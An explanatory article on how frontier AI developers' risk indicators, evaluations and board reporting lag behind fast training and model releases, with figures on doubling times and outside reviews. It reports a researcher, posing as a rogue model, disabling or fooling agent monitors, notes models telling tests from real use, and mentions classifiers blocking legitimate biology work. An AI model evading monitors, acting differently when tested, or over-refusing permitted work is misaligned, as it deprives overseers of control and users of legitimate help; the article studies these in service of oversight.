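# Can AI risk indicators keep pace with training runs and rapid model releases?

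## What is a risk indicator, and how does it reach a decision?

A key risk indicator is a measure used to track the level of a risk, with a set limit. A bank might track the share of its loans that are more than 90 days overdue, and an airline might count hard landings per thousand flights. The indicator is useful because it changes with something harder to observe, and because people have decided in advance what to do when it passes the limit.

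Companies that build frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their time) have begun to use the same approach for a few extreme risks, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and loss of human control over an AI system. They set out their rules in public policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers.

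A model changes throughout its training and often again after release, but the people with the power to stop work see risk figures only at intervals. Even an accurate figure is of little use if it arrives after the decision it was meant to inform.

### Indicators, controls and tolerance

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI development. Most of the team work at SaferAI, an organisation that also rates AI companies' risk management. Their framework starts from a risk tolerance, the level of risk that a developer commits not to exceed, ideally expressed as a probability times a severity per unit of time. The US aviation regulator, for example, allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft.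 No regulator had set an equivalent for AI when the paper was written, so the team want developers to publish their own in the meantime. If necessary, developers can describe the severity in words, for example by setting a limit of a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

Nobody can measure a tolerance directly, so the developer translates it into two kinds of signal. Key risk indicators are proxies for the risk itself, and for AI the most important is what the model can do. Key control indicators, such as the share of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its refusals) that succeed, are proxies for how well the safeguards work. Each signal gets a threshold, the value at which the developer must take a stated action, and the thresholds come in if-then pairs. Campos and colleagues give an example they label fictional: if a model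 reaches 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the developer must protect it to a specified security level to keep the yearly risk of economic damage on the scale of $500 million below 1%.

Any two of tolerance, risk threshold and control threshold determine the third. Suppose a developer tolerates a 1% chance per year of a major AI-assisted intrusion, and estimates that a model scoring 60% would raise the chance to 20% without safeguards. If the chance falls in proportion to the share of misuse attempts that safeguards stop, the safeguards must stop 95% of attempts, since 20% × 5% = 1%. A stronger model that would raise the chance to 40% without safeguards needs safeguards that stop 97.5%. If the safeguards fall short, Campos and colleagues would have the developer pause development until the safeguards improve. They also concede that few safeguards exist against the gravest AI risks,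 which in practice leaves capability as the main thing a developer can adjust. The developer then needs to know early that capability is rising, because it cannot count on strengthening the safeguards at short notice.

The 20% estimate is the weak point. Campos and colleagues would obtain such estimates from structured surveys of experts, anchored to test results, but they admit that quantifying the link between capabilities and harm remains difficult. AI developers have no equivalent of the historical component failure rates that nuclear engineers can often use, which is why, according to the Frontier Model Forum, their risk estimates stay mostly qualitative.

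Risk managers also distinguish leading indicators, which change before harm occurs, from lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened. A model's score on hacking tasks is a leading indicator. It is only as good as the reasoning that connects it to harm. The number of real cyber incidents that a developer traces to its model through usage logs is a lagging indicator. It measures harm more directly, but such counts come too late to be useful when the harm is sudden and irreversible. Campos and colleagues want developers to watch both kinds, along with signals from outside the company, such as growing use of language models by criminals.

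### How a model is made, and where developers measure it

To plan a frontier model, the developer fixes its size and computing budget and runs small experiments. During pre-training, which can take months, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. Engineers save copies along the way, called checkpoints, and can test any of them as a model in its own right. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and adds skills, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs the developer wants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by an international team, finds that capability gains increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it produces an answer. Testing a freshly pre-trained model may therefore reveal rather little about the finished product.

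A developer's own staff and systems often use a model before its public release, a stage known as internal deployment. Updates after release may retrain the model, or they may leave its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged and alter things such as its standing instructions, the tools it can call, or the software that lets it work through a long task in steps. Such additions can raise capability considerably, so the risk can change without any further training.

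*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, covers evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. Developers usually run the fullest round shortly before public release, on a nearly final version of the model. Campos and colleagues would do most of the other work before the main training run, including modelling risks and setting tolerances and thresholds. Developers can also use scaling laws (observed relationships between computing power and performance) to forecast which thresholds a model will cross. That leaves measurement and an open-ended search for surprises for the busy weeks before launch, when commercial pressure to cut corners is greatest. Campos and colleagues still want measurement throughout training, because forecasts can be wrong and a loss of control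 could in principle occur before any release.

The usual instrument is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that would substantially help to cause severe harm. It may be a set of automatically scored hacking problems, a session in which specialists probe the model's knowledge of pathogens, or a trial that compares people who have the model with people who do not. Evaluators want an upper bound on what the model can do, so they have to push it about as hard as a determined attacker would, with good prompts, tools and plenty of computing power. A low score after a half-hearted attempt is almost no evidence that the model lacks the capability.

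Even a careful test can fail to settle whether a model is dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop weapons. It also judges that reliable testing before release has become harder, as models can now more often tell a test from real use.

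### One indicator, from test to boardroom

Suppose a developer keeps 100 network-intrusion tasks and tracks the share that a model solves without human help. From its risk modelling, the developer concludes that a score of 60 becomes unacceptable unless safeguards stop 95% of misuse attempts. Scores are noisy, so it sets its threshold at 50, which leaves a safety margin of ten points.

**Measurement.** An early checkpoint scores 38. Another, from late in post-training, scores 54.

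**Analysis.** The evaluators read the model's attempts and find three tasks that it passed only because of a scoring bug, which lowers the score to 51. They then give the model better tools and more tries, and the score rises to 57. They should report 57, since an attacker would also use better tools and more tries.

**Review.** A risk function, a team that advises on risk but does not build the model, checks the method and looks up the paired control. In the latest round of simulated attacks, the safeguards stopped 90% of misuse attempts, five percentage points below the target, so the team recommends holding the release. Campos and colleagues argue that whoever leads this team, often a chief risk officer, should not also make the decision, because deadlines would bias the advice.

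**Executive decision.** The risk owner, a named senior manager responsible for cyber risk, takes the recommendation to the other executives. Passing a signal to someone with authority to act on it is called escalation. The executives postpone the release and order better filters. Meanwhile, the engineers, whom no one has told to stop, have produced two more checkpoints.

At their next scheduled meeting, the directors read in the board report that the cyber indicator is above its threshold and that work on safeguards continues. The report may describe a model that is no longer the latest.

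Latency is the time between a change in the risk and a decision-maker learning of it. For the directors, it includes every step above plus the wait for a meeting. Reports also lose detail on the way up, so a score of 57 against safeguards at 90% can easily reach the directors as an amber rating. Campos and colleagues warn that each layer of management has reasons to pass on good news, so leaders may see only a small part of what bears on their decision.

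The board of directors oversees the executives and can overrule them, but it does not run the company day to day. A board committee, either a dedicated risk committee or the audit committee, does much of the detailed work on risk. Some developers also give a named officer a say in whether training or release goes ahead.

Internal auditors instead check whether the company's system for measuring and controlling risk works as described. They report to the board, which gives them some independence from the managers whose work they examine. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, sort audits into three levels. For the invented indicator, a model-level audit would check whether the 100 tasks measure skill at intrusion, a system-level audit would check whether the logs and access controls catch misuse, and a governance-level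 audit would check whether the score of 57 reached someone who could act on it. The researchers expect model-level findings to become outdated fastest, because attack techniques and models keep changing, and to cost the most to renew.

### What developers have committed to

Unlike the invented company, most real ones do not have numbers at every step, at least in their published policies. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from the Campos scheme. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary), and "we may" scored lower than "we will". The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying, analysing, treating and governing risks. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more reviewed it for consistency.

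The top score in the first version was 35%. The figures here come from a 2026 revision, which covers the same generation of frameworks and has slightly different totals.

| Developer | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% |
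| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 17% | 20% |
| Best of all twelve combined | 54% | 39% | 75% |

The last row gives the score of an imaginary developer that copied the best provision on every criterion. Of the four dimensions, that score is lowest for risk analysis, which covers indicators and thresholds, so developers have few good examples to borrow from one another.

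No developer stated its risk tolerance as a probability times a severity. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds for risk indicators. A typical framework refers to "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much uplift is meaningful. None scored above 10% on numerical targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum jailbreak rate. This vagueness delays escalation, because people must first agree that a threshold has been crossed.

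OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement was admirably specific. It required a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. No one could therefore say that a model had met it until those months had passed.

Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic full marks on how often to test, for specifying both a time interval and an amount of growth in computing power. Naver scored 90%, and seven developers scored 10% or less. Scores were higher on rules for who decides on a release, with ten developers at 50% or above. But seven scored zero on internal audit, and nine scored 10% or less on having a board-level risk committee. Few developers have written down the number that should prompt a decision, though most have written down how they will make it.

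There are reasons to treat the percentages with some caution. Stelling and colleagues graded documents, and a company may do more or less than it publishes. Anthropic has since replaced the policy they graded. Three of the four authors also helped write the Campos framework that supplied the criteria, and SaferAI contributed to the framework of G42, which came third. But the finding that numbers are missing doesn't depend on the weightings, and anyone can confirm it by opening the documents.

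A separate panel of outside experts, who regularly grade AI companies for the Future of Life Institute, reached much the same view. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that measurable thresholds and clearly defined triggers for safeguards were lacking across the industry. By the following summer, five leading developers had published or updated fuller frameworks. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) still found that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, and it called on Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to set measurable ones.

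## How old is a risk figure by the time a board sees it?

Boards of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, meet about seven times a year on average, according to *Meeting Less, Talking More?* (2025), an article by the consulting firm Korn Ferry. A third of those boards held five meetings or fewer, and 14% held ten or more. The average a decade earlier was eight, so boards have not started meeting more often as technology has sped up.

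Seven evenly spaced board meetings a year would be 52 days apart, and five would be 73 days apart. Real gaps can be longer because companies usually include special meetings in the total. A board that holds four quarterly meetings, plus three more in one month to discuss a takeover, reaches the average of seven but still has gaps of about 91 days.

Only 12% of boards had a committee just for risk, according to Davis Polk's *Benchmarking Against the Spencer Stuart S&P 500 Board Practices Report*, an undated law-firm summary that appears to predate Korn Ferry's figures. At most large companies, then, the audit committee or the full board handles risk alongside its other work.

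### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before such a sale, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The board's safety and risk committee had two members at the time, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell, according to a Reuters story in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

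In the opinion piece *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026), a member of an international AI standards committee, summarises how the company decides on releases. Before each one, an internal team analyses capabilities that could help cyberattackers. Anthropic then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. The board committee helps to oversee this work, but under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (its frontier safety framework), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The assessment needs approval from both the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's systems add little to the risk that other companies' AI already poses.

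The cyber analysis comes before each release, so the executives have fresh results when a release is due. The broader risk assessments, which the company calls Risk Reports, also follow a calendar: version 3 of the policy, adopted in 2026, calls for one every three to six months. Between reports, how current the committee directors' information is depends on when somebody briefs them. Once Anthropic is a listed company, US disclosure rules will require it to state each year how many times its board and its audit, pay and nominating committees met. The rules do not require the same count for a safety committee, although the company could volunteer it.

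Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU requirements, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models, and reviews the framework itself at least every 12 months. It presents material changes in the framework to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which oversees the risks from these models for EU purposes. The framework does not specify how often either body meets or how soon after a test the directors must see the result.

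Six months is meant as a backstop. OpenAI also commits to reassessing a model and updating its report if it has reasonable grounds to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example after further post-training or a serious incident. It says only that it "may" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model. It skips the six-monthly update if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. This is sensible for the outgoing model, but a company that launches models often will mostly produce risk reports at launch, when it is already deciding whether to release.

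### How often the models change

Anthropic's releases in the summer of 2026 give an idea of how often new models come out. The company published its safety test report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Results for Claude Opus 5 from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark, are dated July 24. 9to5Mac reported the next release on September 1, in *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model*, and Reuters reported another on September 22, in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*.

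| Date in 2026 | Model | New or updated, by version number | Days since the previous release |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | New | n/a |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | New | 45 |
| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Update | 39 |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Update | 21 |

The average interval is 35 days. A board that meets every 91 days would see two or three such releases between meetings, and a board that meets every 52 days would see one or two. The July date comes from a test result, so the intervals on either side of it could be off by a few days. The list also leaves out Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic also announced in September and which would lower the average. These releases come from one company in one busy summer, so they don't show that every developer keeps up this pace all year.

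Quarterly reporting is still too slow when updates are counted separately from new models. Fable 5 had an update after 84 days and Opus 5 after 60, both less than a quarter. Directors who read a launch-day score at their next quarterly meeting could be reading about a version the company had already replaced. Version numbers are also a poor guide to risk, since developers choose them partly for marketing, and a small change in number can accompany a lot of new training. Only testing can establish how much the model's abilities have changed.

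Release dates also leave out the time a model spends inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a reply reprinted by the newsletter thezvi that the company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. In the meantime, Anthropic offered them to a limited set of partners for cyber defence. An average S&P 500 board would have met about twice in those four months, so a slow release can give directors time to catch up before the public gets a model. But a director who followed only generally available models would have been about four months behind what the company had.

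### How far capability can move between two reports

The two clocks can be put together with a bit of arithmetic. Suppose the evaluators measure the developer's best model on day 0. Analysis, review and the preparation of board papers take L days, so the directors read the figure on day L. Their next report arrives one reporting interval later, R days after the first, and until then they have nothing newer. Just before that second report, the figure they are relying on is R + L days old. If the capability doubles every D days, it has meanwhile grown by a factor of:

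2^((R + L) / D)

If a board receives a report every quarter (R = 91 days), and we assume that processing takes 30 days (L = 30), a risk figure is up to 121 days old just before the next report. Thirty days is probably too short for some risks, because certain evaluations alone take longer. With a doubling time of 122 days, the capability grows by a factor of 2.0 in those 121 days. The growth since measurement is a factor of about 1.2 on the day the directors read the report, and about 1.5 halfway to the next one.

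The formula describes the developer's best model at any moment, released or unreleased. A single model's abilities do not double just because time passes, although better tools and further training can improve them.

The answer now depends on D. The best-known estimates come from METR, which times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs AI models on the same tasks, and fits a curve of success rate against task length. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, 131 days since 2023, and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly four months, or 122 days. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives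 a similar 4.2 months, using a stricter horizon that requires success 80% of the time.

| Reporting schedule | Greatest age of the figure | Growth if D = 89 days | Growth if D = 122 days | Growth if D = 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 91 days, 30 days' processing | 121 days | 2.6× | 2.0× | 1.5× |
| Every 52 days, 30 days' processing | 82 days | 1.9× | 1.6× | 1.3× |
| Daily, 30 days' processing | 31 days | 1.3× | 1.2× | 1.1× |
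| Daily, 1 day's processing | 2 days | 1.02× | 1.01× | 1.01× |

A day of processing adds as much to a figure's age as a day of waiting for a meeting, because R and L enter the formula in the same way. If a company gives its directors a live dashboard but still takes a month to produce each number, the directors will see month-old numbers. Even so, moving from quarterly to daily reports removes 90 of the 121 days, the largest single reduction in the table.

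### How much to trust the doubling times

The three values of D differ mostly because they cover different periods, and there is no way to calculate which period will best predict the next quarter. If the faster pace since 2024 continues, 89 days will be more accurate, but if that pace was temporary, the longer series is likely to be a better guide.

Recent measurements cannot settle the matter either, because the best models exceed the range that the test can measure reliably. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March, was "at least 16 hours", and METR regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. A lower bound is little help in estimating a growth rate. If the true value was 16 hours, the horizon had grown by about 0.4 of a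 doubling since Opus 4.6, which would be a slowdown. If it was 48 hours, the horizon had doubled twice, which would be a dramatic acceleration.

In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR also corrected its estimates for recent models, reducing them by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or a month of progress at the 89-day pace. The 89-day figure comes from the January table, before the correction, so it may be somewhat inaccurate, but an error of this size at the end of a two-year trend changes the slope only a little.

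A larger problem is that the time horizon mostly concerns software work. It is a plausible stand-in for hacking ability, but a much weaker one for help with biological weapons or skill at manipulating people. To use the formula for one of those risks, a developer needs a doubling time for an indicator of that risk. If the indicator does not grow exponentially, the developer should not use the formula.

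Capability also grows in steps, while the formula assumes a smooth curve. A developer can finish a much stronger model the day after evaluators take their measurement. Directors would then first read the old figure on day 30 and rely on it until day 121, although it reflects none of the jump. The table therefore shows the worst case for the age of a figure on a steady trend, and capability can change by more than that trend implies in a quarter.

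### Why a doubled capability is not a doubled risk

Risk depends on what a model can newly do, who would want to do it, and how well the safeguards hold. Doubling a model's time horizon from one minute to two puts nobody in more danger, but doubling it from 20 hours to 40 could matter a great deal if breaking into a well-defended network takes a skilled person 30 hours.

In the previous section's invented example, the yearly chance of a major intrusion was 20%, and safeguards that stop 95% of misuse attempts cut it to 1%. If attackers mainly lacked something the model cannot provide, such as money or patience, doubling the model's time horizon might raise the 20% to 21%, and the remaining risk would be 1.05%. If the model had been failing at the one long step that stopped most attacks, the same doubling might raise the 20% to 60%, and the remaining risk would be 3%. Capability grows by the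 same amount in both cases, and the formula cannot distinguish between them.

Test scores do not double in the same way either. The invented developer's score of 57 out of 100 intrusion tasks cannot double, so estimating how it would change with the time horizon requires an assumption about how the two are related. Suppose that each doubling of the horizon also doubles the odds of solving a typical task. A score of 49, one point below the developer's threshold, would then rise to 66 after one doubling, which is past its unacceptable level of 60. With a doubling time of 122 days, the score could pass 60 between one quarterly report and the next, while the directors' latest figure was still an acceptable 49.

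### Which decisions can wait a quarter?

A director could fairly reply that boards don't need live data. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the standard division of labour, in which the board selects and oversees the leadership team, and the leaders hire and manage everyone else. On this view, the board's job is to choose good executives and set the direction, and a daily intrusion score would distract directors or, worse, tempt them to meddle.

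Many board decisions can wait for a scheduled meeting. The board can set the company's risk limit then, because that limit does not have to change when the models improve. The safety budget, the audit plan and a routine choice of chief executive can usually wait too. If the board makes any of these decisions six weeks late, it can still correct most of the damage.

Other decisions have to be made within days to be useful, such as whether to continue a training run after a checkpoint crosses a threshold, release a model, let more staff use it, or cut off access after an incident. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall stolen model weights or undo a successful attack. Executives normally make these decisions, so they need the latest figures, while the board mainly needs to know that the executives have them.

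The reply is weaker when the direction depends on capability. A tolerance can stay the same for years, but a threshold or a safeguard target depends on an estimate of what models can do. OpenAI's framework is due for review at least every 12 months. In that time, a capability grows about eightfold if it doubles every 122 days, and 3.6-fold if it doubles every 196 days. Unless something prompts an earlier review, directors can therefore end up overseeing rules that the company wrote for much weaker systems.

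Anthropic also assigns some urgent decisions to its board. When the company relies heavily on the argument that its systems add little to the existing risk, the directors must approve the risk assessment themselves. That argument depends on a comparison with other developers' models, which a competitor can change overnight by releasing a stronger model or withdrawing a dangerous one. If the directors wait for their next scheduled meeting, either Anthropic has to wait too or they will approve an outdated comparison.

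A board also has to supervise executives. If managers routinely overruled the safety team when a launch date was close, they could do it for two or three releases, at the pace of Anthropic's summer releases, before a board that meets quarterly read about the first. More frequent capability scores would not reveal the overrides, but prompt notice of each one would. Sharma wants companies to record the reasons for an override before the release, and to escalate any bypassed safeguard promptly to the responsible board committee.

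Boards can call special meetings at short notice, which removes the wait for the next scheduled meeting, provided that someone knows there is a reason to call one. But a special meeting doesn't shorten testing and review. If those still take 30 days, the directors will see a figure that is a month old.

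## Why do some evaluations finish after the model is released?

Some tests need less than the 30 days allowed above for testing and review, and others need far more. A computer can score a model on a set of hacking problems in hours or days. Specialists who probe a model by hand usually need weeks. A trial with human participants can take most of a year, and by the time the results come out, the developer may have replaced the model several times.

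### Where the time goes

Before evaluators can start, the developer has to give them access, preferably to a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests. Some questions also require access to the company, because prompting a public chatbot cannot answer them. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of a rogue model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR thought current models would find this very hard, because monitors that could also read their planning would catch them almost immediately.

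Evaluators can write test tasks before a model exists and reuse them on successive models until the models get nearly everything right. Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have reached that point, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. The company then has to write harder tasks when it already has a new model to test.

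The evaluators next try to draw out the model's best performance. Suppose they allow five attempts at each of the invented developer's 100 intrusion tasks, with a limit of eight hours per attempt. If they can run 100 attempts at once, the whole set takes at most 40 hours. They then read the attempts, fix a faulty tool, improve the instructions and run everything again. Four rounds, with two days of reading after each, take about two weeks.

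Evaluators often need to know how well people do on the tasks they give models. For HCAST, a set of mostly technical computer tasks that METR published in 2025, skilled people made 563 attempts totaling more than 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work for one person. METR can reuse these results for each new model, but testing better models requires longer tasks, and a 160-hour task takes a person about a month.

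Specialists have to grade open-ended answers, such as a plan for a biology experiment. If three specialists each grade 200 answers at half an hour per answer, each spends 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. After that, someone has to check the method and write up the results.

More computers or staff would speed up most of these steps. They would speed up a trial in which novices learn laboratory work much less, because the cells need time to grow and the novices need time to learn.

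### A biology trial that new models overtook

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory skills that someone could misuse. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without any language models. The developers' safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous biology questions, were off.

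The laboratory work ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Before they were randomly assigned to groups, participants had a four-hour lesson on using language models. They also had safety training, but nobody taught them biology or gave them a protocol. Their tasks followed the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. To count as a success, a participant had to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce the virus. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

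Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models may still have helped with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and the group with models got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean the models hindered people, to 2.62.

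So few people finished that the main comparison is weak evidence for or against an effect from the models. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. We can still be fairly confident that these models did not turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks.

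The paper is dated February 18, 2026, 237 days after the first session. Laboratory work took only 58 of those days, and analysis, writing and other steps before publication took the remaining 180 or so. Organisations that supported the trial may have seen results earlier. In the meantime, the three developers whose models it used kept developing new ones.

| Date | Model released | Days after the last session |
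|---|---|---|
| September 29, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38 |
| November 12, 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 82 |
| November 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 88 |
| November 24, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 94 |
| December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 111 |
| February 5, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 167 |

The list leaves out smaller and more specialised models. Participants also got new models during the trial: GPT-5 on August 7, day 28 of 39, and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, with five sessions left. The result therefore averages over a changing set of models and mostly describes those available in June.

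Anthropic (2026) described the same problem six days after the paper's date, when it announced version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so the results no longer supported a strong argument that the risk was low, or that it was high. The company had looked for better evidence, such as the wet-lab trial, but found that the results didn't settle the question, not least because developers release stronger models before such slow studies finish.

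In such cases, Anthropic says it has added the safeguards anyway as a precaution. This is sensible when evidence is slow to arrive, but it can hinder legitimate work. In the reply reprinted by thezvi, Amodei wrote that the company's classifiers block so much legitimate biology that competitors advertise their more permissive models. He also mentioned "concerning results in bio uplift trials", which suggests that later evidence was less reassuring than the 2025 trial, though he gave no figures.

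### When developers shorten the tests

Some late results come from deadlines rather than biology. The best-documented cases date from 2024 and 2025, and they involve different failures.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. That July, the Washington Post article *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* reported that the company had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It published the model's system card, a report on its testing, on August 8, almost three months after the launch.

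In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that some testers had less than a week to check o3, OpenAI's upcoming reasoning model. Testers had six months for GPT-4 two years earlier. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Former staff also objected that the company tested earlier checkpoints than the ones it released. OpenAI said the two were basically identical.

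Automation can cut tests that a computer can score from weeks to days, but it works poorly for open-ended probing by specialists, who need time to learn how a new model fails. A claim that two checkpoints are basically identical also needs a quick comparison test, or outsiders have to take it on trust.

Google's delay was more in reporting than in testing. The company released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025 and published its model card, a short document on the model's abilities and safety, 22 days later. Asked about the gap, Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model internally (*Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*, 2025). If so, Google's executives had the test results they needed, and only the public got the information late. But users can do the same things with an experimental model as with a finished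 one.

The press accounts of OpenAI relied largely on unnamed staff. They are good evidence that launch dates put pressure on testing, but they provide little evidence of harm because they did not identify a dangerous capability that the shorter tests had missed.

Practice has improved since. METR examined GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the test results could be misleading. METR also tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute had access to GPT-6 Astra before its launch. Google published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro on launch day in November 2025. These improvements apply to evidence that takes days or weeks to gather, so a trial like Hong's would still finish after the model's release.

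### How long outside reviews take

Outside reviewers usually start later than the developer and often finish much later. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and published the model's time horizon on May 8, five to ten weeks later. This was before the general release in June but months after Anthropic first had such models. METR took a similar time to publish its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on AI agents inside four developers. The assessment window closed on March 16, and the report came out in May.

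METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's own risk assessments.

| Anthropic's document | Its date in 2026 | METR's review | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | February 11 | March 12 | 29 |
| February Risk Report, on automated research | February 24 | May 8 | 73 |
| August Risk Report, on misalignment | August 14 | October 20 | 67 |
| August Risk Report, on automated research | August 14 | November 5 | 83 |

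The second of those reviews appeared on May 8, the same day as the Mythos result. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. That conclusion covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not apply to Mythos, a stronger Anthropic model.

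The August reviews allow a direct comparison of quick and thorough work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review "relatively lightweight" and relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. For the section on automated research (AI doing the work of AI researchers), METR had far more access, including test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The deeper review came out only 16 days after the lighter one, so the extra access seems to have been well worth the delay.

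METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders therefore learned of a possible early warning 113 days after July 15, which is nearly a full doubling on the four-month estimate. Anthropic's staff had the underlying data throughout but interpreted it differently. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* also quotes METR as saying that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

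While METR worked, Anthropic finished training one internal model in August or September and another in September or October, besides the public releases already listed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR avoided judging only outdated models by studying the whole company up to October. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was therefore much more current than its review of the August report, though both came out on the same day. METR had already concluded by June that periodic assessments of a whole company look more promising than an assessment of one model at its release.

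The October assessment's main estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the pace, Anthropic makes as much progress during an 11-week review as it used to make in 22 weeks. In the podcast transcript *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez makes the general point that if AI helps to build each model sooner, people have less time to check one before it starts helping to build the next.

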